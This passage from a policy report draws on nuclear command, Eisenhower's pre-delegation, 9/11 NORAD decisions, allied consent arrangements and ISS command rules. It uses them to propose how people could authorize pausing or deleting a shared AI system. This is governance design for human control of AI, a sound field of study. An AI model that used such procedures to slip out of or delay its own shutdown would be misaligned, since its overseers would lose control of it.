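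1. The president chooses a strike option, usually from a book that a military aide carries in a briefcase known as the "football".
2. The president reads a code from a card, the "biscuit", to officers at a command center, probably the one in the Pentagon. The code proves who is speaking and does not unlock any weapon.
3. The center sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. This can take as little as a minute.
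4. Each crew opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message.
5. The crew members turn their keys at the set time. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

The two-person rule applies at the end of this chain. Each land-based missile crew has two officers, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to *Two-man rule* from The President and the Bomb. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people. The rule also covers access to a weapon for other purposes, including maintenance. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two people who know the task and have passed a reliability check.

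Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch them. A launch would still go ahead if the other three crews refused or were lost in an attack.

The president can order a nuclear launch without a second person's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the consent of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command.

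Officers must follow only legal orders, which gives them some room to question a strike. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information rather than say no. That could slow a president who wanted to start a war without warning. It would do much less if missiles were already on their way, because there would be no time for questions.

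The two-person rule protects against a rogue officer or a forged order, but not against a president's bad decision. A similar rule for an AI company's engineers would have the same limit. Two engineers could confirm that a shutdown order came from the chief executive, but they would have no authority to decide whether it was wise.

Succession rules determine who may give an order, but a substitute also needs a credential to prove that authority, whether in nuclear command or at an AI company. Hayes (2026), in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, published a December 2017 email in which the command's chief lawyer dealt with both problems. He cited the Succession Act on who would hold the president's powers if there were neither a president nor a vice president. Most of his detailed analysis remains secret, including how officers would authenticate that person.

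The command centers also have substitutes. If an attack destroys the one in the Pentagon, officers on an aircraft can take over its work, and one such aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes. This devolution is quick because the second team already has the equipment and training it needs.

### Eisenhower's advance instructions

In the 1950s the United States had poor warning systems and no reliable way to send a president's order to its forces. President Eisenhower responded by giving the military authority in advance, a practice called pre-delegation. In April 1956 he authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. A broader authorization followed in May 1957, and he approved detailed instructions for commanders in late 1959.

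*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command among those authorized in advance to use nuclear weapons. The instructions described several kinds of major attack, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or a large assault on American forces abroad. They did not always require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons first. If Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons.

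The instructions to Strategic Air Command in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed commanders to act only when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president "or other person empowered to act in his stead". Their authority lasted only until they could reach one of those people. They also had to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation", a phrase that reflects Eisenhower's revisions.

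The Atlantic commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and use all available means to find out whether an attack had occurred. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, he could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible. Much of the memorandum is still secret, so other safeguards may have applied. But under the published rule, silence counted as evidence of an attack, even though a technical failure can also cause silence.

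Eisenhower gave commanders more freedom where a mistake would do less harm. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports a 1964 summary of the rules by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser:

- Against bombers in the upper atmosphere or submarines at sea, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president.
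- After an attack on American forces abroad, a commander first had to make "every effort" to reach the president or a successor, as far as the survival of his command allowed. He could then strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.
- A strike on Soviet territory was allowed only if the United States itself was under attack and the president could not be reached.

At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower worried that giving this power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". In December he insisted that the senior commanders should not pass the power down without his specific approval. He also wanted a senior Pentagon official to meet the commanders and check that they all understood the instructions in the same way. An AI company could meet with its duty officers for the same purpose, since two people can interpret "severe incident" very differently.

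Allied governments had much less say. The instructions made retaliation from a friendly country's territory subject to any agreement with its government. But John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allies who learned of the instructions would try to restrict the use of the weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower therefore let only six or seven commanders read them and made each certify that he had shown them to nobody, so the allies could not consent to the plan.

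In January 1961, Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war if he faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president. Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this. Standing orders known as "Furtherance" called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended major changes to these orders. Johnson ordered commanders to answer a conventional attack only with conventional weapons, and further amendments aimed to remove the automatic response.

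Later presidents withdrew the remaining advance authority. The last formal grant, to the commander of North American air defense, appears to have ended in 1992. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications and warning systems also made the decision easier, because commanders were less likely to be cut off.

### March 30, 1981

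At 2:27 p.m. on March 30, 1981, a gunman shot President Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Vice President George H. W. Bush was in Texas, and his plane lacked secure voice communications. Surgeons operated on Reagan under general anesthesia that afternoon.

Once Reagan was unconscious, he could not sign a letter handing over his powers. Bush and the Cabinet could have declared him unable to serve, but they did not. The Succession Act did not apply, because the vice president was alive and able to serve. Fred Fielding, the White House counsel, had papers ready for a transfer by Reagan or by Bush and the Cabinet. Richard Darman, another aide, locked them in his safe, and nobody signed them. Officials held back partly because they worried that a transfer would alarm the public and foreign governments.

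Shortly after 4 p.m., Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told reporters that he was "in control here" until Bush returned. He also said that his office came directly after the vice president's in the line of succession, although two leaders of Congress come between them. Bush reached the White House at about 7 p.m., four and a half hours after the shooting.

Reagan had also lost the code card he needed to prove his identity. Knight-Boyle reports that Reagan was separated from the military aide with the football, and that hospital staff threw away Reagan's clothes with the card in them. The FBI later recovered the card from a hospital trash can.

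If a missile warning had come at 4 p.m., officials would have needed a written declaration from Bush and most of the Cabinet within minutes. The country had a healthy successor, a legal procedure and finished paperwork, but no rule that transferred power automatically. FEMA's passive trigger is meant to prevent this kind of failure in federal departments.

Presidents have since become more willing to transfer power before medical treatment. On July 13, 1985, Reagan signed a letter that made Vice President George H. W. Bush acting president from 11:28 a.m. to 7:22 p.m. while surgeons operated on Reagan's colon, though Reagan doubted that the 25th Amendment was meant for such a short absence. George W. Bush formally used Section 3 of the amendment in 2002 and 2007, and Biden did so for 85 minutes in 2021. All of these procedures were planned, so the president could sign a letter beforehand,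 which is not possible when a president is shot without warning.

### January 2024

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had surgery for prostate cancer in December 2023 and returned to the hospital with complications on New Year's Day. His deputy, Kathleen Hicks, was on vacation in Puerto Rico. The table is based on the Washington Examiner's *Austin transferred power after taking meds that could affect cognitive function* and other news reports on the later official inquiry.

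| Date in January 2024 | What happened | Who held the powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ambulance took Austin to Walter Reed, a military hospital | Austin |
| 2 | He moved to intensive care, without secure communications, and transferred certain powers | Hicks, for those powers |
| 4 | Hicks learned that he was in the hospital | Hicks, for those powers |
| 5 | Austin resumed his duties from the hospital | Austin |
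| 6 and 8 | He had procedures under moderate sedation | Austin, since he made no transfer |

Hicks therefore held some of the secretary's powers for two days without knowing why. The reason mattered because a deputy may leave a difficult decision for a boss who is on a long flight and due back in a few hours, but should plan to make it herself, and probably to return to Washington, if he is in intensive care. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon also had no "common understanding" that Hicks was legally the acting secretary. Her subordinates might have questioned her authority if she had given a disputed order.

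According to the Washington Examiner, a Pentagon spokesman later denied that the chain of command had ever lapsed. That may be formally true, since either Austin or Hicks held the powers throughout, but on January 6 and 8 the person who held them was under sedation. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) examined the handling of the absences in *Review of Responsibilities and Actions Related to the Secretary of Defense's Hospitalizations*. It found no harm to the department's operations but concluded that the risks had increased unnecessarily.

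The Pentagon changed its procedures within weeks. It added more recipients to the list for transfer notices, including the White House Situation Room, and required each notice to include a reason. When Austin went back to the hospital on February 11, the department informed the White House, Congress and the public the same day. The White House also reviewed how Cabinet members report their absences.

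Austin agreed with all 20 of the inspector general's later recommendations, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *IG Releases Review of Austin Hospitalization* (2025). The department had still not fully adopted its new practices in June 2024. The Federalist's *Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin Went MIA Twice Last Year* (2025) quotes the inspector general's finding that the department did not report two transfers of authority that month to Congress, although the law required it to.

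Whenever the power to stop a model passes to a deputy, an AI company should automatically notify the deputy and the cloud host. The notice should include when the transfer starts, which powers it covers, and whether anyone can still consult the absent executive. The company can describe the executive as "in the hospital and unreachable" without giving a diagnosis.

### A pause is not a launch

The Department of Defense describes its aim for nuclear weapons as an "always/never rule". A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. The two-person rule serves the "never" requirement. It adds some delay, which is accepted because an unauthorized explosion would be catastrophic and irreversible.

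Pausing an AI system usually differs from launching a nuclear weapon, because delay is often more dangerous than an unauthorized pause. One trained person should be able to order the pause, and a second should review it soon afterwards. Where hospitals or power grids depend on the model, an unauthorized pause could be an attack. But authenticating the order removes much of that risk, and it takes less time than finding a second person to agree.

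American officials gave up pre-delegation for nuclear weapons because a commander who was cut off could start a war that nobody could undo. A pause can be reversed, so their decision is weak evidence against letting a duty officer pause an AI system. As under Eisenhower's conditions, the authority should belong to a few named posts, lapse when the usual decision-maker can be reached, and not pass further down without approval. Trying every channel first would take too long, so it would be better to require a fixed number of calls within a fixed time. Like Eisenhower's commanders, the duty officer could have more freedom to take limited steps than to halt the whole service.

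Deleting the last copy of the weights is much closer to a launch, because nobody can reverse it. At least two people should carry it out, after each has checked that the order is genuine and names the right files. Silence from the people in charge is a good reason to pause a system, but neither silence nor any other passive trigger should ever lead to deletion. The "Furtherance" orders tied an irreversible act to a president's disappearance, and Johnson's advisers were right to want them changed.

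Each country that shares the system should also be able to veto its deletion, a check that nuclear command does not have. A president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch partly because enemy missiles may arrive within half an hour. There is rarely a comparable deadline for deleting an AI system once it is paused and its weights are encrypted, as OpenAI's were in July. The countries can take days to examine the evidence while the system stays paused.

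## NORAD on 11 September 2001

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a military headquarters that Canada and the United States have run together since 1958 to watch and defend their airspace. On September 11, 2001, its American commander spent part of the crisis in a car, and a Canadian general was running its operations center inside a Colorado mountain. President George W. Bush was on an airplane with unreliable telephone lines. Vice President Dick Cheney ordered hijacked airliners shot down, but the last of them had already crashed, and the pilots under NORAD's control never received the order.

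### One commander, two governments

Canada and the United States created NORAD because consulting each other during an attack would take too long. Previously, national commanders consulted each other before carrying out separate plans. In the founding exchange of notes, the Government of Canada (1958) explained that this arrangement had become inadequate against a sudden attack. The two governments would instead approve a single plan in peacetime and let one headquarters carry it out.

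The current NORAD agreement dates from 2006. Under the text published by the Government of Canada, the commander answers to both governments through the most senior military officer of each. The commander and the deputy must come from different countries, and both governments must approve both appointments. When the commander is absent, the deputy takes command. The 1958 agreement contained the same rule on absence, so that rule almost certainly applied in 2001. By tradition the commander is American and the deputy Canadian, according to National Defence, Canada's defense department.

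NORAD's commander has only "operational control", which means directing what the units do. Each country decides which forces to lend and remains in charge of their discipline and permanent bases. The commander and the deputy remain subject to their own countries' laws and policies. A Canadian officer with operational control can therefore send an American fighter across the border, but cannot make a decision that the United States reserves for its own leaders. Shooting down an airliner was one of those decisions. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, found that before the attacks it was generally understood that such an order had to come from the president or the secretary of defense.

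### Two air traffic centers ask for help

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had a procedure for hijackings. Controllers would tell their supervisors, who would pass the news up to headquarters in Washington. Headquarters would ask the Pentagon for a fighter escort, the defense secretary's office would approve it, and the order would go down through NORAD. The procedure was designed for hijackings in which there was time for all these steps and the hijackers wanted to land somewhere.

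The center in Boston did not follow the procedure and telephoned NORAD's northeastern sector, in Rome, New York, directly at 8:37 a.m. The sector's commander asked General Larry Arnold, who led NORAD's forces in the continental United States, for permission to launch fighters. According to the 9/11 Commission, Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." The call gave the military nine minutes' notice before the first airliner hit the World Trade Center, more than it got for any of the other three hijacked airliners.

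The FAA's air traffic control center in Cleveland, which was tracking United Airlines Flight 93, followed the rules. At about 9:36 it offered to call a nearby military base itself, but the FAA's national command center replied that people much higher up had to make that decision. At 9:49 the command center asked FAA headquarters whether to request fighters and was told that "everybody just left the room". Four minutes later two senior officials were still discussing it. Headquarters never made the request. The Pentagon's command center learned of the hijacking from the White House at about 10:03, the minute the plane crashed, and NORAD's northeastern sector learned of it only at 10:07.

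A call at 9:36 would have given the sector 27 minutes' warning. That might not have been enough to intercept the airliner, but launching fighters would not have committed anyone to shooting. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Kevin's NORAD HQ notes* (2004), General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, told investigators that a commander loses nothing by launching aircraft and can always call them back. The same reasoning supports letting any employee pause a research test.

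### The order and the crash of United 93

Cheney was in a shelter under the White House when a military aide told him that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles from Washington. The aide asked for authority to engage it, and Cheney said yes. A few minutes later the aide said it was 60 miles away, and Cheney again said yes. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania. The Secret Service had been relying on FAA information that probably showed the flight's projected path rather than its real position.

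| Time, a.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:34 | FAA headquarters learns of the hijacking of United 93 |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes |
| 10:07 | NORAD's northeastern sector first hears of the hijacking |
| Shortly after 10:10 | The sector tells its pilots over Washington that they may not shoot |
| Between 10:10 and 10:15 | Cheney first authorizes fighters to engage |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls Bush, who confirms the order |
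| 10:31 | The authorization reaches the sector |
| 10:42 | Other fighters begin taking off from Andrews Air Force Base with permission to shoot |

The Commission estimates that if the passengers had not fought back, United 93 would have reached Washington no earlier than 10:13 and probably before 10:23. The authorization would have reached the sector 8 to 18 minutes too late. NORAD officials maintain that they would have shot the airliner down anyway. The Commission doubts this because the pilots did not know that the threat came from airliners, the sector did not know where the flight was, and a commander was unlikely to order a shootdown without authorization from Washington.

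### Whether the president had approved

The vice president is not in the military chain of command, which normally runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander. Cheney had no authority under the presidential line of succession either, because Bush was alive and able to serve. His order was therefore valid only if he was passing on a decision by Bush.

Cheney and Bush both said that Bush had agreed. Cheney recalled telephoning him soon after entering the shelter's conference room, at about 9:58, and Bush remembered the conversation too. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, heard Cheney tell the president that the air patrols were up and would want to know what to do, and then heard him say "Yes sir."

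No document records that call. The Commission warns that the records are incomplete, but Cheney's wife and his chief of staff were both taking notes nearby, and neither noted it. Joshua Bolten, a White House aide at the same table, had heard no earlier discussion with the president and suggested that Cheney call him to confirm the order. The logs record the confirming call at 10:18. Lee Hamilton, the Commission's vice chair, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* that the only evidence of the president's order was the statements of the president and Cheney.

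Rice's account makes an earlier call likely, though she could not hear Bush's side of it. If Bush first approved the order at 10:18, Cheney had acted without authority for up to eight minutes. This made no practical difference because the order did not reach the sector until 10:31. But if a pilot had shot down an airliner at 10:16, the legality of doing so would have depended on what two politicians remembered. A written delegation made in advance would have avoided this problem.

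Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld could have given the shoot-down order himself. He was at the Pentagon when American Airlines Flight 77 hit it at 9:37, and he went out to the parking lot to help the rescuers. Bush could not reach him for a time. They spoke briefly shortly after 10:00 but did not discuss a shoot-down, and Rumsfeld did not join the military's conference call until shortly before 10:30. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was out of the country.

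The 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, a preliminary staff paper, tentatively concluded that someone below the president and the secretary of defense may have had the power to order a shootdown. NORAD's rules let its commander, General Eberhart, declare an aircraft hostile and order an attack on it even in peacetime, and their definition of a hostile force included civilians and terrorists. However, the rules seemed to have been written for attacks from abroad. In NORAD's exercises, decisions about airliners had always gone up to national leaders, with plenty of time to decide, so its officers had practiced waiting for an answer. A duty officer at an AI company could likewise wait for permission they don't need if every drill ends with a call to the chief executive.

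### Why the pilots never heard

An officer at the White House began relaying Cheney's authorization to the Pentagon within minutes, but it moved slowly from there, according to the staff paper. At 10:16, Arnold's headquarters in Florida told another sector that peacetime rules still applied. At 10:26 it repeated this and added that national leaders were working on changes. Arnold's staff sent out the authorization by instant message at 10:31, writing that the vice president had cleared them to intercept suspicious aircraft "and shoot them down if they do not respond".

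In Rome, New York, a supervisor read the message aloud, and a controller replied that the director of operations was saying no. The sector's commander told the Commission that he did not pass the order on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it. The pilots over New York and Washington received only one instruction, which was to identify each aircraft's type and tail number.

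The pilots had not received the shootdown order, but their superiors believed they had. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already brought down "a couple of aircraft", though they had not fired at anything. In 2004 Eberhart still assumed that the order had reached them.

The officers in Rome were understandably confused, because the message permitted them to shoot but didn't specify how long a pilot should wait for a response or how to tell a hijacked airliner from one with a broken radio. Their caution was also lucky, because by then no hijacked airliner was left in the air. At about 10:30, people in the White House shelter heard that another aircraft was 5 to 10 miles away. Cheney again said to take it out, but it turned out to be a medical helicopter.

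Officials could have written most of such an order beforehand. A prepared order to halt an AI system could state which copies to stop, what the engineer should do first, and when the order expires. It should also require the engineer to tell the person who gave the order once the system has stopped.

### The fighters from Andrews

A second group of fighters did have permission to shoot. General David Wherley, who commanded an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington, heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air, and contacted it. An agent with a phone at each ear relayed instructions to him from another agent at the White House, who said they came from the vice president. The fighters were to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol.

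Wherley translated this into the military term "weapons free", which leaves the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. He gave that instruction to the fighters that took off from 10:42 onward. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known about these fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew of them that morning. The fighters were soon circling the same city as another group of armed aircraft, which had orders only to identify what they saw.

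Wherley's pilots got a usable order faster because it passed through fewer people. But nobody in that chain could check that it came from Cheney, and nobody told NORAD. If someone at a ministry phones a cloud host directly while the developer is following the official plan, the host and the developer may likewise work against each other. The host could still act on the call if it first calls back on a number agreed in advance and then tells everyone else in the plan.

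### A Canadian in charge of the operations center

Major General Eric Findley, a Canadian, was NORAD's director of operations. He had been on shift overnight for an exercise and was at breakfast when the first report of a hijacking arrived. *We Knew We Had a Deliberate Action* (Kampouris, 2002) describes him as being "in the chair", confirming the launch of the first American fighters and ordering as many more into the air as possible. *Memorandum for the Record* (Kara, 2004), an interview note, mentions another Canadian there, the navy captain Michael Jellinek, who was the command director and passed on that first report.

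Eberhart, the American commander, was at his headquarters, several miles away. He hesitated to leave because dead spots on the road could cut him off from national leaders, but he set off at about 9:30, during an apparent lull. He was still on his way when the American vice president's shoot-down order came over the conference call. He believed that a "Gen. F", apparently Findley, a Canadian, had told him about it.

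Findley was not legally standing in for Eberhart, because he was neither the commander nor the deputy and the two men spoke by telephone several times. If Eberhart had been out of contact long enough to count as absent, command would have passed to the deputy, another Canadian. The agreement does not say how long that is, and American rules on absent officials have the same weakness.

Findley explained the limits of his power in Legion Magazine's *Canadian Eric Findley on overseeing Norad's 9/11 response*. In an extremely urgent case, he could have decided to shoot down a foreign military aircraft attacking from outside. But NORAD treated any aircraft that had taken off inside the United States or Canada as friendly, so he had no such power over the airliners. An American in the same post would have had the same limits.

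Glesby and Lackenbauer (2025), in *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America*, credit Findley with the order to close American airspace, and Charron (2026) writes that he oversaw its clearing. The Commission, however, attributes the order for all aircraft to land to Ben Sliney, a civilian manager at the FAA. Findley himself said that NORAD began emergency control of air traffic while the FAA was grounding aircraft, so he most likely supported Sliney's decision with a military measure of his own.

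American pilots followed a Canadian's directions that morning because both governments had accepted this arrangement decades earlier and their officers worked together every day. Nobody had to ask whether a foreigner could launch the fighters. A joint duty desk for a shared AI system would need the same preparation, because an engineer who first hears of the foreign duty officer during an emergency will probably call her own boss instead of following that officer's instructions.

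### Decisions over Canada

Canada kept its own authority over shoot-downs. That same day, a Korean Air 747 with more than 200 people aboard approached the west coast, and controllers suspected a hijacking. Military officials needed approval to shoot it down if it turned hostile, and according to Wings Magazine, they asked Prime Minister Jean Chrétien at his residence. The airliner had not been hijacked, and it landed safely in Whitehorse.

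The United States later gave some military commanders the power to order a hijacked airliner shot down at once. Canada still required a direct order from its government, according to a press report summarized by OODA Loop (2004), which describes a hypothetical desperate phone call to a cabinet minister in Ottawa as an airliner approaches. A Canadian general told a parliamentary committee that a shoot-down over Canada remained a Canadian political decision (openparliament.ca). He added that the Americans would not decide alone "unless they thought that there was a threat to the United States." The published agreement does not include that exception, but the United States would probably act on it if it saw such a threat and nobody in Ottawa answered.

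In February 2023, when the Canadian prime minister and the American president could both be reached, an American F-22 under NORAD's command shot down an unidentified object over the Yukon. The Government of Canada's *NORAD Authorities and Operations* says that the prime minister directed this and the president concurred. A White House statement quoted in CTV News' *NORAD shoots down unidentified object over Yukon, PM Trudeau says* says that both leaders authorized it and that President Biden authorized the use of the American fighters. The accounts differ in emphasis but are compatible, since the aircraft were American and the airspace was Canadian.

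American forces brought down three other objects over American territory or waters that month, including a Chinese balloon. They acted under US Northern Command, a purely American headquarters led by the same general as NORAD. The United States can therefore use its own forces at home without waiting for Canada. Each partner in a shared AI system should keep a similar power to disconnect its own users and equipment.

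### Two keys and the host's consent

NORAD is an integrated command, in which two countries place forces under one commander in advance. Britain and the United States used a different arrangement for the 60 Thor nuclear missiles based in England from 1959 to 1963. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, and the United States owned the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Unlike the ordinary two-person rule, this "dual-key" system let each government physically block the other from using the weapons.

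If either government had been unreachable, its officer should have withheld his key and the missile should have stayed on the ground. That rule works well for a weapon but not for an emergency shutdown, which either government could block by failing to answer.

A third arrangement relies on the consent of the country that hosts a facility. In January 1952, Winston Churchill and President Truman publicly confirmed that the use of American air bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments. Under a secret procedure agreed in 1958, the president and the prime minister were to speak personally. But Britain had no physical control over the American bombers. If the prime minister had been unreachable, the promise would have required the Americans to hold the bombers back, and Britain would have had to rely on their good faith to do so.

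Consent of this kind works well when there is time to ask for it. In April 1986 Margaret Thatcher agreed to let American aircraft based in Britain bomb Libya, after several days of messages between London and Washington. If missiles had been minutes away, a British official would still have had to find her before she could agree.

Australia gives its consent further in advance. Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, is a ground station for American intelligence satellites, which the two countries staff together. Australian governments say that it operates with their "full knowledge and concurrence". Ministers have explained that concurrence means approving the station's presence and functions, not each task. The station can therefore keep working at night without anyone contacting a minister, but Australia may discover afterwards that it supported an operation Australia would have refused.

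The country that hosts the servers of a shared AI system could use either version. It could require a joint decision before anyone uses the model for a new purpose, where a few days' delay does little harm, and approve routine work and the emergency pause in advance. The host's police can also enter the data center, a power Britain did not have over the bombers.

### Canada's alert in October 1962

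An integrated command can still stall if one partner must approve each step. On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. American forces moved to DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness on a scale from 5 down to 1, and NORAD asked Canada to bring its air defense forces to the same level.

Canadian Prime Minister John Diefenbaker could be reached but would not decide. An American envoy had briefed him only about two hours before Kennedy's speech, although the two governments had written in 1958 that NORAD increased the importance of "the fullest possible consultation". His cabinet debated the alert without agreeing to it. Douglas Harkness, the defense minister, quietly told the armed forces to get ready anyway. Diefenbaker approved the alert on October 24, about two days after the request.

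The delay probably did little military harm, because Harkness had already acted and American units did not have to wait for Canada. The political damage was greater. A minister had secretly acted without his prime minister's approval, American officials had learned that Canada might hesitate in a crisis, and Canadians could no longer be sure that the United States would consult them. If the Soviet Union had attacked on October 23, Canadian crews would have been relying on an order their own prime minister had declined to give.

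Harkness was probably right about the danger, but an agreement should not depend on a minister disobeying. The two governments could have let NORAD's commander raise the alert in both countries for 48 hours, then let their cabinets decide whether to extend it. Raising readiness is reversible, and Diefenbaker would have kept the power to end the alert.

### When one side does not answer

The table shows what each arrangement does if one government cannot be reached, and which decision about a shared AI system it would suit.

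| Arrangement | If one government cannot be reached | Suitable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated command | The commander or deputy carries out the plan both approved; reserved decisions wait | Pausing the system |
| Two keys | Nothing happens | Deleting the last copy of the weights |
| Host's consent to each use | The other side should wait, but may be able to go ahead | New or disputed uses |
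| Host's consent to a function | Approved work continues | Routine operation |

The integrated command is the only one of the four designed to let someone act in a new emergency without calling both capitals. It works only for decisions the governments have handed over. In 2001 they had not handed over the decision to launch fighters after a hijacked airliner or the decision to shoot one down. Arnold launched fighters anyway and left the approvals for later, which was a small risk because he could recall the fighters. The decision to shoot had to pass from a shelter in Washington through several headquarters. A joint duty desk that may only recommend a pause would face the same delay.

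Diefenbaker's hesitation also shows that an agreement needs separate rules for silence, indecision and refusal. If a government does not answer, its deputy on the joint desk can act for it. If it answers but cannot decide, the pause should take effect after a fixed time, such as fifteen minutes, and last until both governments have met. If it clearly refuses, the other government should still be able to disconnect its own users, but a deputy should not overrule a minister who has answered.

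## Command and disposal of the International Space Station

The International Space Station (ISS) is a laboratory about 250 miles above the Earth, run by five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries. NORAD's two partners can each take back the aircraft they lend, but the station's partners have joined their modules, so a fault in one country's part can move everyone else's. The partners let whoever is on duty deal with such a fault within minutes, but they took more than seven years to agree on who would do what if the station had to come down early.

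### One station with several owners

The negotiators had to decide whether to register the station as a single object or register its parts separately, and they chose the parts, according to Zhukov's *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (1999). Under the agreement they signed in January 1998, which appears in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps "jurisdiction and control" over them and over its own nationals anywhere on board. A Japanese astronaut working in the American laboratory therefore remains under Japan's jurisdiction.

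The station has to run as a single system, so the United States, through its space agency, NASA, is responsible for overall management, overall safety requirements and planning of joint operations. The other partners manage their own modules and write detailed safety rules for them. Joint management bodies aim for consensus, and separate memoranda between the agencies set out how to decide when they don't reach it.

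The partners also waive most damage claims against one another. If a controller wrecks another country's equipment while saving the station, that country generally cannot sue, unless the damage was willful. The partners remain liable to outsiders, such as someone whose house is hit by debris. A similar waiver among countries sharing an AI system would make it easier for a duty officer to order a pause.

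Another clause prevents a government from blocking a prosecution by staying silent. If an astronaut damages another country's module, the astronaut's own government has the first claim to prosecute. After the two governments consult, the other country may prosecute instead if the astronaut's government agrees, or if it gives no assurance within 90 days that it will pursue the case.

Any country can leave the agreement with a year's notice. If Canada left, it would have to give the United States the drawings, software, spares and anything else needed to keep using the Canadian equipment, because the agreement calls Canada's contribution essential. A company that leaves a shared AI system should likewise have to hand over whatever the others need to stop the system.

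### The commander and the flight director

Every partner had to approve a code of conduct before sending anyone to the station. The text is in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Space Flight*, 14 CFR 1214.403). An astronaut sent by NASA who willfully breaks the code of conduct risks up to a year in prison. The table lists its main rules on command.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Rank | The commander is the highest authority among the crew in orbit and may come from any partner country |
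| Scope | The commander's authority covers all modules, equipment, crew members and activities on board, and private belongings where safety requires it |
| Means | The commander may use "any reasonable and necessary means", consistent with the flight director's authority |
| Limit | Anything outside the commander's authority belongs to the flight director |
| Reporting | The commander must keep the flight director fully and promptly informed, including in emergencies |
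| Review | Questions about the commander's use of these powers go to the flight director "as soon as practicable", and from there to the appropriate authorities |
| Succession | A joint panel of the partners fixes the order among the crew before the flight |

The flight director directs the mission from the ground, and someone must hold that post at all times. Because the flight director has every power that the commander lacks, one of them always has the authority to make an urgent decision.

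In an emergency, the commander may change the crew's work without asking anyone if necessary to deal with the unexpected, protect the crew or the station, or carry out critical flight operations. Crew members normally need the flight director's permission to alter or remove equipment, but any of them may do so without permission when immediate safety depends on it. If the radio failed during a fire, the commander could therefore have the crew seal off the burning module. If that did not contain the fire, they would move to the spacecraft that brought them. Both steps are standard responses, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024).

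The panel's list prevents two astronauts from different countries from both claiming command. The code does not define when a commander is unable to serve. It leaves the change of command to the flight rules, which the agencies set before a mission so that they have less to discuss during it.

The code makes it much easier to stop a medical experiment on a crew member than to start one. Starting requires written approval from an international review board and the crew member's consent. If the experiment becomes dangerous, the board, the crew's doctor, the flight director or the commander may end it, and the decision is final. The crew member may also withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

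### The thruster firing of July 29, 2021

The new Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the station on the morning of July 29, 2021. About three hours later, its thrusters began firing while it was still attached. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a software failure that had set off a command to withdraw, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021).

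Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director who handled the emergency in Houston, was not scheduled to work that day. The list is based on his New York Times interview, reprinted in the NZ Herald, except where it cites another source.

1. The chief flight director, Holly Ridings, asked Scoville to take over the rest of a colleague's shift. He had just plugged in at the console when the warning board lit up, at 11:34 a.m. Houston time.
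2. Scoville wondered whether the alarm was false, then saw the thrusters firing on video. Nick O'Dosey, the controller responsible for the station's orientation, confirmed that it had lost control, according to his employer, Odyssey.
3. Russian controllers told Scoville that they could not switch Nauka off. It took direct commands only from a ground station in Russia, and the next pass over Russia was 70 minutes away.
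4. Scoville declared a spacecraft emergency, which brought extra American antennas into use. Controllers told the crew what was happening and what to do.
5. Controllers locked the solar panels in place by remote command, and the astronauts locked the radiators.
6. Thrusters on Zvezda, an older Russian module, pushed against Nauka's. When that seemed too weak, thrusters on a docked Russian cargo ship joined in.
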